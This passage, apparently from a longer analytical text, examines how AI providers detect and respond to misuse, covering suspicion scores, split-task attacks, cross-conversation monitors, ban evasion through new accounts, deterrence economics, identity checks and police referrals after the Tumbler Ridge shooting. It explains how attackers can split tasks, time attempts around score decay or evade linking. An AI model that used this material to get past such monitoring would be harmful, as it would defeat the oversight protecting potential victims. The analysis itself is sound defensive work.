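CoopGuard, the decoy system from the previous section, uses a score of this kind. Li and colleagues argue that without such a memory an attacker can keep probing at little risk, since he learns something from every refusal and no evidence accumulates against him. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* that a later version cut successful attacks by 69 percent on average, compared with other defences. The system also misleads attackers, so the result doesn't show how much the score contributed. The tests also covered only repeated attempts at the same goal, not tasks split into parts.

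The effect of a decaying score depends mostly on how quickly it decays. Suppose each failed attempt adds 1 point and the provider acts when the score reaches 3. A user who knows this and wants to avoid action has to wait for his score to drop from just under 3 to just under 2 before he tries again. If the score halves every 30 days, the wait is 18 days. He can make about 23 attempts in the first year, for a 69 percent chance of success, which is hardly better for the provider than strikes that lapse after a month. If the score halves every 180 days, the wait is 105 days, and he can make only six attempts, for a 26 percent chance.

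Slow decay hurts the security tester who gets one false flag a month, because she now reaches the threshold at her fourth flag. The provider can reduce this problem by adding fewer points for weaker evidence. If each of her flags adds only 0.2, her score levels off at about 1.8. This works only if the provider can tell her flags from the patient user's, and a classifier score alone may not be enough to do that.

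CoopGuard's score decays with each new message, so a long harmless exchange soon lowers it. That may be acceptable within one conversation, but an account's score should decay with calendar time, because harmless messages are easy to produce.

A provider can't detect a task split across many requests from a running suspicion score alone, however slowly the score decays. If the suspicion for every request is close to zero, the total will be too. The provider also has to keep some record of what the requests were about.

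### Anthropic's hierarchical summaries

Anthropic developed one such record when it released Claude's computer-use tool in October 2024. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a web page may be testing the page or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Only the pattern of requests distinguishes the two. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how the company looks for such patterns in two stages.

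First, a language model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the original text and images may run to hundreds of thousands. The summary includes what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on how that person uses the tool. The report describes the different kinds of use, analyses possible harms, assigns a harm tier and cites typical interactions. Staff use the tiers to decide which reports to read.

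If a reviewer agrees that a report points to a violation, they open the cited conversations and a random sample of the user's other conversations. The random sample is important because the model chose the citations to support its conclusion. A user whose five cited conversations suggest a click farm may have 300 others that show he tests websites for a living.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. At that rate, a report based on 200 summaries could still include about eight inaccurate ones. The published figures don't cover the reports, which are harder to grade because they contain broader inferences, but Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice.

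The summaries also revealed harms that nobody had listed in advance, including attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst conduct the team had found at the time was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic later extended the method to harmful cyber use, and says it helps reveal automated influence operations, in which no single post has to break a rule.

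### OpenAI's safety summaries

Anthropic's summaries go to reviewers, who can then act on the account, whereas OpenAI gives its summaries to ChatGPT to improve its replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries as short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, the company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mental health specialists advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

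Suppose a user talks one evening about wanting to hurt a colleague and asks the next day when the office car park is busiest. The second question looks ordinary on its own, but with the note ChatGPT can withhold the answer and try to calm the user or steer him towards help. These responses are the lowest steps of a ladder, and the user can keep his account.

OpenAI reported these increases in the rate of safe responses. The figures for separate conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

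| Where the earlier warning signs were | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the same long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| In a separate conversation | 52% | 39% |

These are relative gains on internal tests that OpenAI built from hard cases, and the announcement doesn't give the starting rates. A 52 percent gain could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 50 to 76 percent. In the first case, the model would still fail in most of the dangerous cases. The tests measured whether the model replied as OpenAI intended, not whether anyone was safer afterwards.

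In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score deserves more attention, because an error in a note can affect every conversation in which ChatGPT uses it. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and those written without them. The company says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where an honest professional's history is much more likely to look suspicious.

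### Newer defences from 2026

Isak and Dressman propose Magnet, a system that keeps a list of what each user has obtained from the agent. Experts first break known kinds of attack into components. After each session, a language model marks on the user's list the components that the agent's answers supplied. Magnet flags the user when the list contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack. It ignores the reasons users give, since anyone can invent a plausible one.

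In a test on 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0 percent of the attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6 percent. A third detector, which kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages, caught 72.0 percent. However, Magnet can only find attacks that an expert has already broken down.

Magnet's published scores imply that about 95 percent of its flags were correct, but attacks were far more common in the test than in real use. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, among a million users of whom 1,000 are malicious, it would flag 750 malicious users and about 36,000 innocent ones, so only 2 percent of flags would be correct. The real share could be higher, since some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks and probably looked more suspicious than ordinary use.

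The system in Brown and colleagues' 2026 study looks for related requests across the whole service. An ordinary monitor scores every request, and the system then groups requests on similar subjects. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8 percent of attack campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55 percent. The advantage was larger at 10 to 1, and Brown and colleagues expect it to narrow as harmless traffic grows. Even at 100 to 1, a sample with 272 harmful conversations would include about 400 harmless ones in which the system wrongly refused something.

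The timing of a monitor's alarm matters, as well as whether it raises one. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) marked the stretch of each conversation between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. With false positives allowed in up to 10 percent of harmless conversations, most of the monitors flagged between 78 and 96 percent of the split tasks, but none of these placed the first flag inside the marked stretch more than half the time. Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. When a flag comes early, the user may have done nothing yet that distinguishes him from an honest one.

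The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. With most of the models that the researchers used as monitors, the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. That makes sense if the provider uses flags to interrupt the agent, since it has already refused. But if the provider also uses flags to assess users, the request may still be useful evidence, as in the case of the man and his former girlfriend's mailbox, where the agent refused every request on Monday.

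### Privacy, lasting suspicion and computing

A monitor that looks for split tasks has to keep a record of requests that were harmless when the user made them. This is more intrusive than recording only violations, because it affects every user. Summaries contain less than full conversations, but they can do more damage if leaked, because a sentence such as "may be planning to hurt a colleague" is easy to find and lacks context. Anthropic applies the same access controls to its summaries as to the original conversations. OpenAI keeps its notes separate from ChatGPT's general memory and limits how long it stores them. A provider could also keep full summaries only for users whose activity has raised some concern, though this would miss the most careful attackers.

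A long memory also makes it harder for a user to recover from one bad day. Suppose a grieving man spends an evening making threats he doesn't mean, and his risk score rises to 2.5. With a threshold of 3 and a score that halves every 180 days, a single false flag in the next 58 days would put him over the threshold. If the score halved every 30 days, that period would be about 10 days. Magnet is stricter because it never removes anything from a user's list. A web designer who builds login pages one year and writes email software the next could gradually accumulate the components of a fake login scam on their list without planning one.

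Keeping old suspicious examples can also distort a monitor's judgements about other people. In two months of adversarial testing, Brown and colleagues found that ambiguous examples stayed in their 2026 monitor's memory too long and caused many false positives. They then removed duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious examples in each group.

Following the decision rule for thresholds, a provider can limit the damage by using old, weak evidence only for mild steps, such as a cautious reply or a review. It can also apply the evidence only to requests on the same subject. The grieving man's threats are a reason for care if he asks about weapons, but not if he wants help with his taxes. If a reviewer investigates the threats and finds no danger, the provider should remove the points they added to his score.

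The computing required limits how much a provider can examine. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, and the company says it has to limit both the extra computing and the effect on harmless use. A second model that reads every conversation in full could need many times as much computing as a small classifier. Suppose a quick check takes 1 unit of computing per conversation and a careful reading takes 20. Doing both for every conversation would take an average of 21 units, but reserving the careful reading for the most suspicious 1 percent lowers the average to 1.2. The 2026 monitor works roughly this way and adds almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic. However, the better model then reads only what the quick check flags, and the quick check is most likely to miss the requests in a well-split task.

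In the mailbox case, even a short note from Monday would have let the agent identify on Tuesday whose messages the man wanted. But the account that asked about the same mailbox the following week had no history to summarise. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that stateful defences lose much of their value when the provider can't link requests to one person.

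## Users who return under new accounts

A response ladder depends on the provider recognising the same person when they return. If the man who wanted his former girlfriend's messages can get a new account for $5, he can escape a warning, a suspension or a closure for little more than that.

### What a new account is worth

Suppose getting the prohibited help once is worth $200 to a user. Each account allows him three attempts before the provider closes it, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. His chance of succeeding on one account is

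1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.26 percent,

so a fresh account is worth about 0.1426 × $200 ≈ $28.50 to him. If accounts cost $5, he should keep buying them. He will need seven on average, and will spend about $35 to gain $200. If they cost $50, he would spend an average of $350, so he has no reason to begin.

The provider can also make each account less useful to a returning user. Closing accounts after one failed attempt would reduce the value of an account to him to $10, but would also remove many innocent users. Better safeguards that cut his chance of success to 1 percent per attempt would reduce the value to about $6, barely more than a $5 account costs him.

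Subscription prices deter only the less valuable kinds of misuse. ChatGPT Plus costs about $20 a month, according to *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026) by the German IT firm ctsd, so it would still be worth buying in this example. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. A user with the same odds would buy the $100 plan only if a success were worth more than about $700 to him. Someone stealing from companies might well expect that much, but many students with honest questions couldn't afford the plan.

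### Cheap pseudonyms

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), the economist Eric Friedman and the information scientist Paul Resnick describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online group. After its members threw her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then another. After a similar deception, a group for parents of premature babies began checking that newcomers really were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some of them.

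In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. In every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done before, but a player can take a new name for free and then look exactly like a newcomer.

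When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the last round. This rule fails if new names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate again. Friedman and Resnick's solution is that newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat them in their first round, and the newcomers accept this in order to become established. Nobody then gains by discarding a good name, but honest newcomers suffer for offences they didn't commit.

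They prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. It might seem fairer to distrust newcomers only after an established player has cheated, since only then could one of them be a cheat in disguise. But in a large group somebody slips in almost every round, so newcomers would almost always be under suspicion. If *α* is the share of players who leave each round, the dues use up a fraction

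α ÷ (2 − α)

of what full cooperation would give. If people stay for ten rounds on average, *α* is 0.1 and the loss is about 5 percent. If they stay for four, it is about 14 percent. The dues are therefore a heavier burden in a community where people come and go quickly.

An entry fee removes the need to mistreat newcomers, but it burdens poor players more than wealthy ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. A wealthy player gains 1 by cheating once, so the fee must cost him at least 1 to stop him from cheating and re-entering. The same fee would cost a poor player 100, but his whole time in the game is worth only about 10 to him.

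An AI provider's users mostly deal with the provider, not with one another. The provider can set rules for everyone and enforce them centrally, which Friedman and Resnick recommend wherever possible. But these rules still apply to accounts rather than people, so the provider must either give full trust to users who return under new accounts or give less trust to honest newcomers.

### Whether penalties should rise at all

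A ladder that goes from a warning to a suspension to a closed account is a schedule of rising penalties. Courts and regulators widely use such schedules, but economists have found them hard to justify. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, explains why. In the standard theory, the penalty should match the harm of the act, and a second offence does no more harm than the first. If the act should never happen, a high enough first penalty will deter every rational offender, so there is no need for a higher penalty for a second offence.

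Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, goes further and finds that penalties should fall from the first offence to the second. In his model, a person can commit a crime up to twice and gains *b* from each crime. The authorities catch each offence with probability *p* and can take no more than the person's wealth *W* in total fines, so a larger first fine leaves less for the second. They want to deter everyone with the lowest possible *p*, because detection is expensive.

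The best split is to take everything for the first offence and nothing for the second. An offender can pay the second fine only if he has already been caught once, so that fine is less likely to be collected and deters less. The hardest plan to deter is then to offend once, and to offend again only if caught, since the second crime is free. To make even this plan unprofitable, the authorities need

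p = b ÷ (W − b).

Suppose an offender has 100 and would gain 10 from a crime. The table shows the lowest detection rate that deters him under three ways of dividing the same fines.

| First fine | Second fine | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 11% |
| 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 25 | 75 | 40% |

The rising schedule needs more than three times as much detection as the falling one. If this model described AI accounts, a provider should close an account at the first violation instead of issuing a warning.

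But Emons assumes that nobody breaks the rule by accident and that the authorities never punish an innocent person. In a model by Chu, Hu and Huang that he describes, courts sometimes convict the innocent. Shifting a little of the penalty from the first offence to the second then leaves deterrence unchanged and does less harm to innocent people, since few of them are wrongly convicted twice. Emons (2007), in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, adds accidental offences to his own model. Penalties should then still fall for repeat offences if the gain from the crime is small, but rise if it is large. Rising penalties make honesty more attractive, rather than crime less attractive, because they punish an honest person's occasional slip more lightly.

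A different reason for rising penalties comes from Polinsky and Rubinfeld's 1991 model. In it, some of an offender's gain is acceptable to society and some is illicit, and the authorities can't observe the illicit part. A person who offends again after paying a fine probably has a high illicit gain, so a heavier penalty may be needed to stop him. But rising penalties are best only for certain values of the model's parameters.

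Mungan's *Repeat Offenders* (2010) shows that rising penalties can be best when offenders learn to avoid detection. Dana (2001), also summarised by Emons, argued for falling penalties, because the authorities watch known offenders more closely and so catch them more often. On a single AI account, the user learns to avoid detection while the provider watches him more closely. When he moves to a new account, he keeps what he has learned, but the provider loses track of what it knew about him. By Mungan's reasoning he should now face a heavier penalty, but the provider will treat him as a first offender.

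In Miceli's own model, the reason for a mild start is the cost of punishment. Some people will offend whatever the penalty, and punishing them severely the first time is expensive and achieves nothing. If they make up a fifth of the population, letting first offences go and punishing only the second is cheaper than a stiff first penalty when punishing one person costs more than four times the harm from one offence. This is plausible when the punishment is prison and the offence is minor theft. Closing an account costs a provider almost nothing, so the argument supports a mild start only if the provider counts what innocent users lose.

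| Assumption | Kind of penalty it favours | Does it hold for AI accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities can take only a fixed total | Falling | Mostly, since closing the account is usually the most a provider can do |
| Nobody is punished by mistake | Falling | No |
| Known offenders are easier to catch | Falling | Only while the provider can recognise them |
| Innocent people are rarely punished twice | Rising | For most users, but not for security testers and others whose work resembles misuse |
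| Repeating an offence reveals a high gain | Rising | Often, with the same exceptions |
| Offenders learn to avoid detection | Rising | Yes, for strategic users |
| Punishment is expensive | Rising | Cheap for the provider, expensive for innocent users |

The best argument for starting an AI ladder with a warning is that flags are often wrong, but the deterrence models give that argument only qualified support. When a mistake is very unlikely, Emons's first result adds to the case for skipping the warning. All of these models assume that the authorities can recognize a second offence. A provider that can't will keep imposing the first penalty, even if it intends penalties to rise.

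### Linking accounts

The most direct remedy is to work out which accounts belong to the same person. When OpenAI bans someone for an offence, it may also ban their other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones.

Linking raises the price of a usable account. If the provider recognises 80 percent of a banned user's new accounts before he can use them, he has to buy five $5 accounts to get one that works. Each usable account then costs him $25, still slightly less than the $28.50 it is worth. At 90 percent the cost is $50, and the attempt no longer pays.

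Linking a user's accounts puts his other accounts at risk. A strategic user may keep his everyday account clean and misuse a cheap one. Suppose the everyday account holds work worth $300 to him, and each time he fails on a cheap account, there is a 20 percent chance that the provider will close both. If he fails on 86 percent of cheap accounts, each one costs him an extra 0.86 × 0.2 × $300 ≈ $52 on average. This may deter him more than any warning on the cheap account.

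Some new accounts will be wrongly linked to banned users, because people share computers, cards and networks with their families, colleagues and fellow library users. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 new accounts belong to banned users. The provider correctly links 80 of them, but also wrongly links 0.5 percent of the other accounts, or about 500. Only 14 percent of its links are then correct. Under the decision rule for thresholds, a link like this can justify reduced permissions or a request for more evidence, but not another ban. If the new account then asks about the same mailbox as the old one, the provider has much stronger grounds for concluding that both belong to one person.

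### Limits on devices and payment cards

A provider can also limit how many accounts one device or payment card may hold, without determining who owns them. Press reports say OpenAI began doing this at the start of November 2026. According to 机器之心, the limits cover the paid Go, Plus and Pro plans, and users who exceed them see the message "Device limit reached". ctsd adds that logging out of one account does not make room for another, and that OpenAI had not published the exact limits.

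ctsd relies on other reports for the change and 机器之心 gives no source, so neither amounts to confirmation from OpenAI. They agree on the outline, and limits of some kind probably exist. The numbers, and how OpenAI treats families who share a computer, remain unclear. OpenAI's account-sharing policy restricts each account to one person, who may use it on several devices. It therefore tells a couple with one laptop to have two accounts, which is exactly the kind of household that a strict device limit could catch.

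ctsd says OpenAI wants the limits to stop people from combining several cheap subscriptions to get more use than one allows. The limits could also deter misuse, since a person who has to find another device or card for each new account pays much more than $5. But the reports mention only paid accounts. If free ones are exempt, the limits wouldn't deter someone who can use free accounts for his attempts.

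A few days later, many users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) says they included subscribers paying $200 a month. 机器之心 lists shared and resold accounts among those hit hardest. It mentions the device limits as one possible explanation for the closures, but calls all the explanations speculation. Some affected users said that only they had ever used their accounts. If OpenAI did close accounts because it had linked them to others, wrong links could explain these complaints.

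### Verified access

Besides using account linking and device limits to catch people who hide their identity, a provider can offer verified access, which gives people a reason to reveal it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, is a way to identify people with a legitimate reason to do the high-risk security work that its classifiers block. Approved security professionals get advanced capabilities and classifiers that block less of their work.

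The programme used to have a single level of access and now has three.

| Tier | Who can apply | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Stronger login security from 15 December 2026 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Stricter security requirements |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | An in-depth review together with the US government |

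Applicants fill in one form, and Anthropic places them at the highest tier their information supports. They must show who they are, describe their security work and attest to the security controls for the tier. An organisation applies once and its administrators assign places to staff, so the permission belongs to the organisation and an employee can't simply apply again under another name.

Monitoring continues after verification. The usage policy still applies in full, and the programme normally requires Anthropic to have people review automated flags and to retain data so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations already exempt from data retention may use the programme without it, which leaves reviewers much less to examine if something goes wrong. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control, which would be a reasonable compromise if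 reviewers could still see it when needed.

Approved access is useful to a response ladder mainly because it gives users something to lose. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw the permission. A security company that lost it could not get it back by paying $5, and might have to explain the loss to its clients. Narrowing the permission is also a milder step than closing the account. If a company's staff used Red Team Access carelessly, Anthropic could move the company to Defense Access and let its ordinary work continue.

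Under the programme, a company may use its access on its own code and systems but needs separate approval to serve customers. So far, Anthropic accepts applications only for managed services, in which the company's own staff operate the model and the customer receives a finished report or repaired code, and not for products that customers operate themselves. Without these limits, a banned user could get the same help by becoming a customer of a verified company, whose good record would hide him.

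OpenAI appears to have an equivalent, but the reports of the November closures contain little information about it. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) mentions a Pro subscriber who lost an account without warning although he was reportedly enrolled in an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity specialists. The story is unconfirmed, and the closure may have had nothing to do with his security work. If it is accurate, it shows designers why the part of a company that closes accounts needs access to the findings of the part that verifies users.

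### Permissions that grow with a good record

Most users will never apply for a verified tier. A provider can instead give every new account fewer permissions and add more as the user builds a good record. This is a version of Friedman and Resnick's dues. For a new account, the agent might write and answer questions on the first day, but not send bulk email or operate other people's websites until a month has passed.

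Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers on low stakes wastes more than making them pay dues to established members, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up. For an AI provider, low stakes also limit the harm a returning user can do before anyone recognises him, a benefit which their model does not include. In the mailbox case, the day-old account would not yet have been able to operate an email site, whatever story came with the request.

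Users can get around permissions that grow with account age by opening accounts in advance. Someone who opens ten accounts today will have ten month-old accounts after waiting a single month. These permissions therefore work best alongside limits on how many accounts can share a device or payment card, which make it expensive to keep many accounts in reserve.

Another option is a refundable deposit, a version of which Friedman and Resnick mention. Suppose a new user deposits $50 before using the riskier tools and gets it back after six months without confirmed misuse. The strategic user in the example would lose $50 with each closed account, more than the account is worth to him, while an honest user would normally lose only the use of the money. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because a deposit needs a central authority to judge who has misbehaved, and many internet users distrusted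 such authorities. An AI provider already makes these judgements. To avoid profiting from closing accounts, it could give forfeited deposits to charity instead of keeping them, as Friedman and Resnick suggest for fees.

| Remedy | Effect on a returning user | Burden on honest users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account linking | He loses many new accounts before he can use them | Bans meant for relatives or colleagues | Wrong links outnumber right ones when banned users are rare |
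| Device and card limits | Each account needs another device or card | Trouble for households and shared computers | May not cover free accounts |
| Identity checks | He needs another person's identity | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of people without documents | Stolen and borrowed identities |
| Growing permissions | He has to wait, and can do less at first | The same wait for every newcomer | He can prepare several accounts at once |
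| Deposit | He loses it with each closed account | Money tied up | Excludes the poor and barely affects the rich |

### Anonymity, exclusion and stolen identities

Identity checks can deter people who need anonymity, even when the checks work perfectly. Friedman and Resnick point out that support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some guarantee of anonymity, and that whistleblowers and political dissidents depend on it too. People bring similar subjects to AI agents, and a woman planning to leave a violent husband, for example, may not ask for advice if she first has to upload her passport.

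A provider can prevent repeated new accounts without learning anyone's name. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that the trouble comes from disposable identities and not from anonymity itself. They propose giving each real person one pseudonym, checked at gatherings that people attend in person. Friedman and Resnick had proposed something similar with cryptography, which they explain by analogy with carbon paper:

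1. The user writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. An intermediary checks the signature and confirms that she has never asked for a pseudonym for this service before.
3. The intermediary signs the outside of the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
4. She opens the envelope and shows the signed letter to the service.

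The intermediary knows that a user has a pseudonym but not which one, and the service knows the pseudonym but not her name. If she uses the pseudonym immediately after requesting it, someone comparing the times could guess that it is hers, so she should wait before using it. An AI provider that adopted this system could make bans last, because a banned person could not get a second pseudonym. A mistaken ban would last just as long, so the system needs quick appeals and expiring penalties even more than ordinary accounts do.

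Exclusion is harder to avoid. Someone may fail an identity check simply because they have no passport or bank card. Verified programmes also favour people with employers. Anthropic admits independent researchers, volunteer software maintainers and bug bounty hunters only to its lowest tier. It also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, so a careful team may be refused because of the country it works in. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

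The damage depends on how much a person can do without verification. Anthropic lets everyone use its generally available models to review code for security, repair known flaws and look for new ones in their own software. An unverified tester can therefore still do some of their work. A provider could reduce the damage further by accepting other evidence, such as confirmation from a client or from the maintainers of a project the person has worked on. It should also avoid requiring verification for ordinary use, where doing so would prevent little harm and exclude many people.

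A user can also defeat an identity check for the price of a stolen or borrowed identity. If one that passes costs $60, the check stops a user who values an account at $28.50, but not one who values it at $285 because he stands to gain $2,000 from a success. If the provider bans a stolen identity, its real owner may later be unable to open an account. The provider therefore needs a way for owners to reclaim their names, ideally one that doesn't depend on the documents the thief used.

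A thief may also prefer to take over an account the provider has already approved. Anthropic's login rules for Defense Access users aim to prevent this. By 15 December 2026, these users must adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, which work like passwords for software. Until then, their keys expire after seven days, so a stolen key is useful only briefly.

### Open-weight models

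None of these remedies applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A user who runs one on their own computer has no account for a provider to warn, suspend or close. Nobody checks their identity or sees how many attempts they make.

This limits what account rules can achieve and changes the incentive to evade them. Suppose the user could get a result worth $150 from an open-weight model. Success with the provider's stronger model would then add only $50, and an account would be worth about $7 to him instead of $28.50. A fairly small obstacle would drive him away, but most of the harm would still happen.

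As with suspensions, the provider has to compare its model with what the user could get elsewhere. This favours strict checks for rare and dangerous capabilities, which is roughly how Anthropic uses its tiers, and light checks for help that is widely available. The provider has to repeat the comparison as open-weight models improve, or it may keep requiring identity documents for capabilities that anyone can get from a downloaded model.

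The comparison should include effort as well as ability. The man with the mailbox might find an open-weight model that would do what he wanted, but he would have to choose one, set it up and connect it to a browser. Someone acting in anger may give up before finishing, while a professional criminal will do the work once and reuse it. So account rules can still protect the former girlfriend from him, though they would do little against a professional.

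## Human review and reports to the police

Closing an account, or making it harder to open a new one, changes only what a person can do with one company's service. But if the provider refers him to the police, they may question him, search his home or detain him, and the provider has no control over which. If the report was a mistake, the provider can restore his account the same day, but it can't undo an arrest or make his neighbours forget it. Officers who believe a man is planning to kill someone will probably come armed, so a mistaken report can get an innocent person shot.

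Some strategic users could exploit that danger for swatting, which means making a false report so that armed police raid a victim's home. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* asks how OpenAI would stop a swatter from posing as someone else and typing threats into ChatGPT. A provider therefore has to check who wrote the messages as well as what they mean, for example by checking whether they came from the account owner's usual device.

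### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and closed it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner shot dead her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), she then killed five pupils aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant at her former school. She also injured 27 people before killing herself.

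OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the account and did not report it to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had considered a referral in June but found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold at the time. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it discovered it now.

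She also confirmed that the shooter had a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. The letter doesn't include the date when the shooter opened the account. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) and *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) both report that the shooter used it to get around the ban.

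In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Victims and families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco that month. Thirty more plaintiffs followed in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation. The province sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. It wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, and damages for costs such as a replacement school.

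The two sides disagree about most of what lies behind the admitted facts.

| Question | OpenAI's position | The plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided against a referral? | It denies that particular executives took part | Safety staff wanted to call the police, and company leaders overruled them |
| Did the June conversations call for one? | Not under its threshold at the time | Yes |
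| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It refused more than 1,800 prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times | It accepted and reinforced her violent thinking because of a defective design |

The claim that leaders overruled their staff relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, and no court has tested it. The content of the chats is also uncertain. *Mother Jones* published what it said were the shooter's conversations in September, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that a judge has refused to keep the logs secret, so the court record may settle what the chats contained.

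OpenAI cites its 1,800 refusals to one user in its defence, and the count does suggest that the model often behaved as intended. For a graduated response ladder, though, each refusal is also evidence about the user. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company's filing also covers her reaction to updates from autumn 2025, so she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban. The published count doesn't show how many of the refusals came after June or how many days they spanned.

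British Columbia alleges that one phone call could have prevented the killings. This is possible, but nobody has yet shown what the police would have found in June or what they could legally have done. The case is stronger evidence against banning a user without following up. When a provider closes the account of someone who may be dangerous, it stops seeing what they write, but they can continue under another account. If reviewers are worried enough to consider a referral but decide against it, they could keep the case open, look for new accounts and set a date to reconsider.

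### How OpenAI decides whether to call the police

OpenAI described its present procedure in April 2026. It has four stages:

1. Automated systems flag activity, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, act on a violation or pass the case on.
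3. Investigators look more deeply at a small number of cases and assess the overall risk with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

The criteria don't require a stated target, means and time, so a strategic user can't avoid a referral just by leaving one out. But this flexibility means relying more on the reviewer's interpretation, and an angry man's fantasy or a novelist's draft may lack the same details.

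OpenAI hasn't published a definition of "imminent". The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the flag, which is a long time for an imminent risk, yet the company says it would now refer that account to the police. Either it would judge the June conversations differently or it uses the word more broadly than most people do. OpenAI could clarify this in the Community Safety Report it has promised for early 2027 by including a few anonymised cases that it referred and a few that it didn't.

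The procedure covers harm to others. In September 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). ChatGPT directs people in crisis to helplines instead. OpenAI may also notify parents of a teenager's possible acute distress if the parents' and teenager's accounts are linked, and in April 2026 it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact. A relative can visit unarmed and usually knows the person better than an officer does. But a relative can also be the intended victim, as two were in Tumbler Ridge, so reviewers should check for that before they tell anyone.

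### More than 200 referrals in three months

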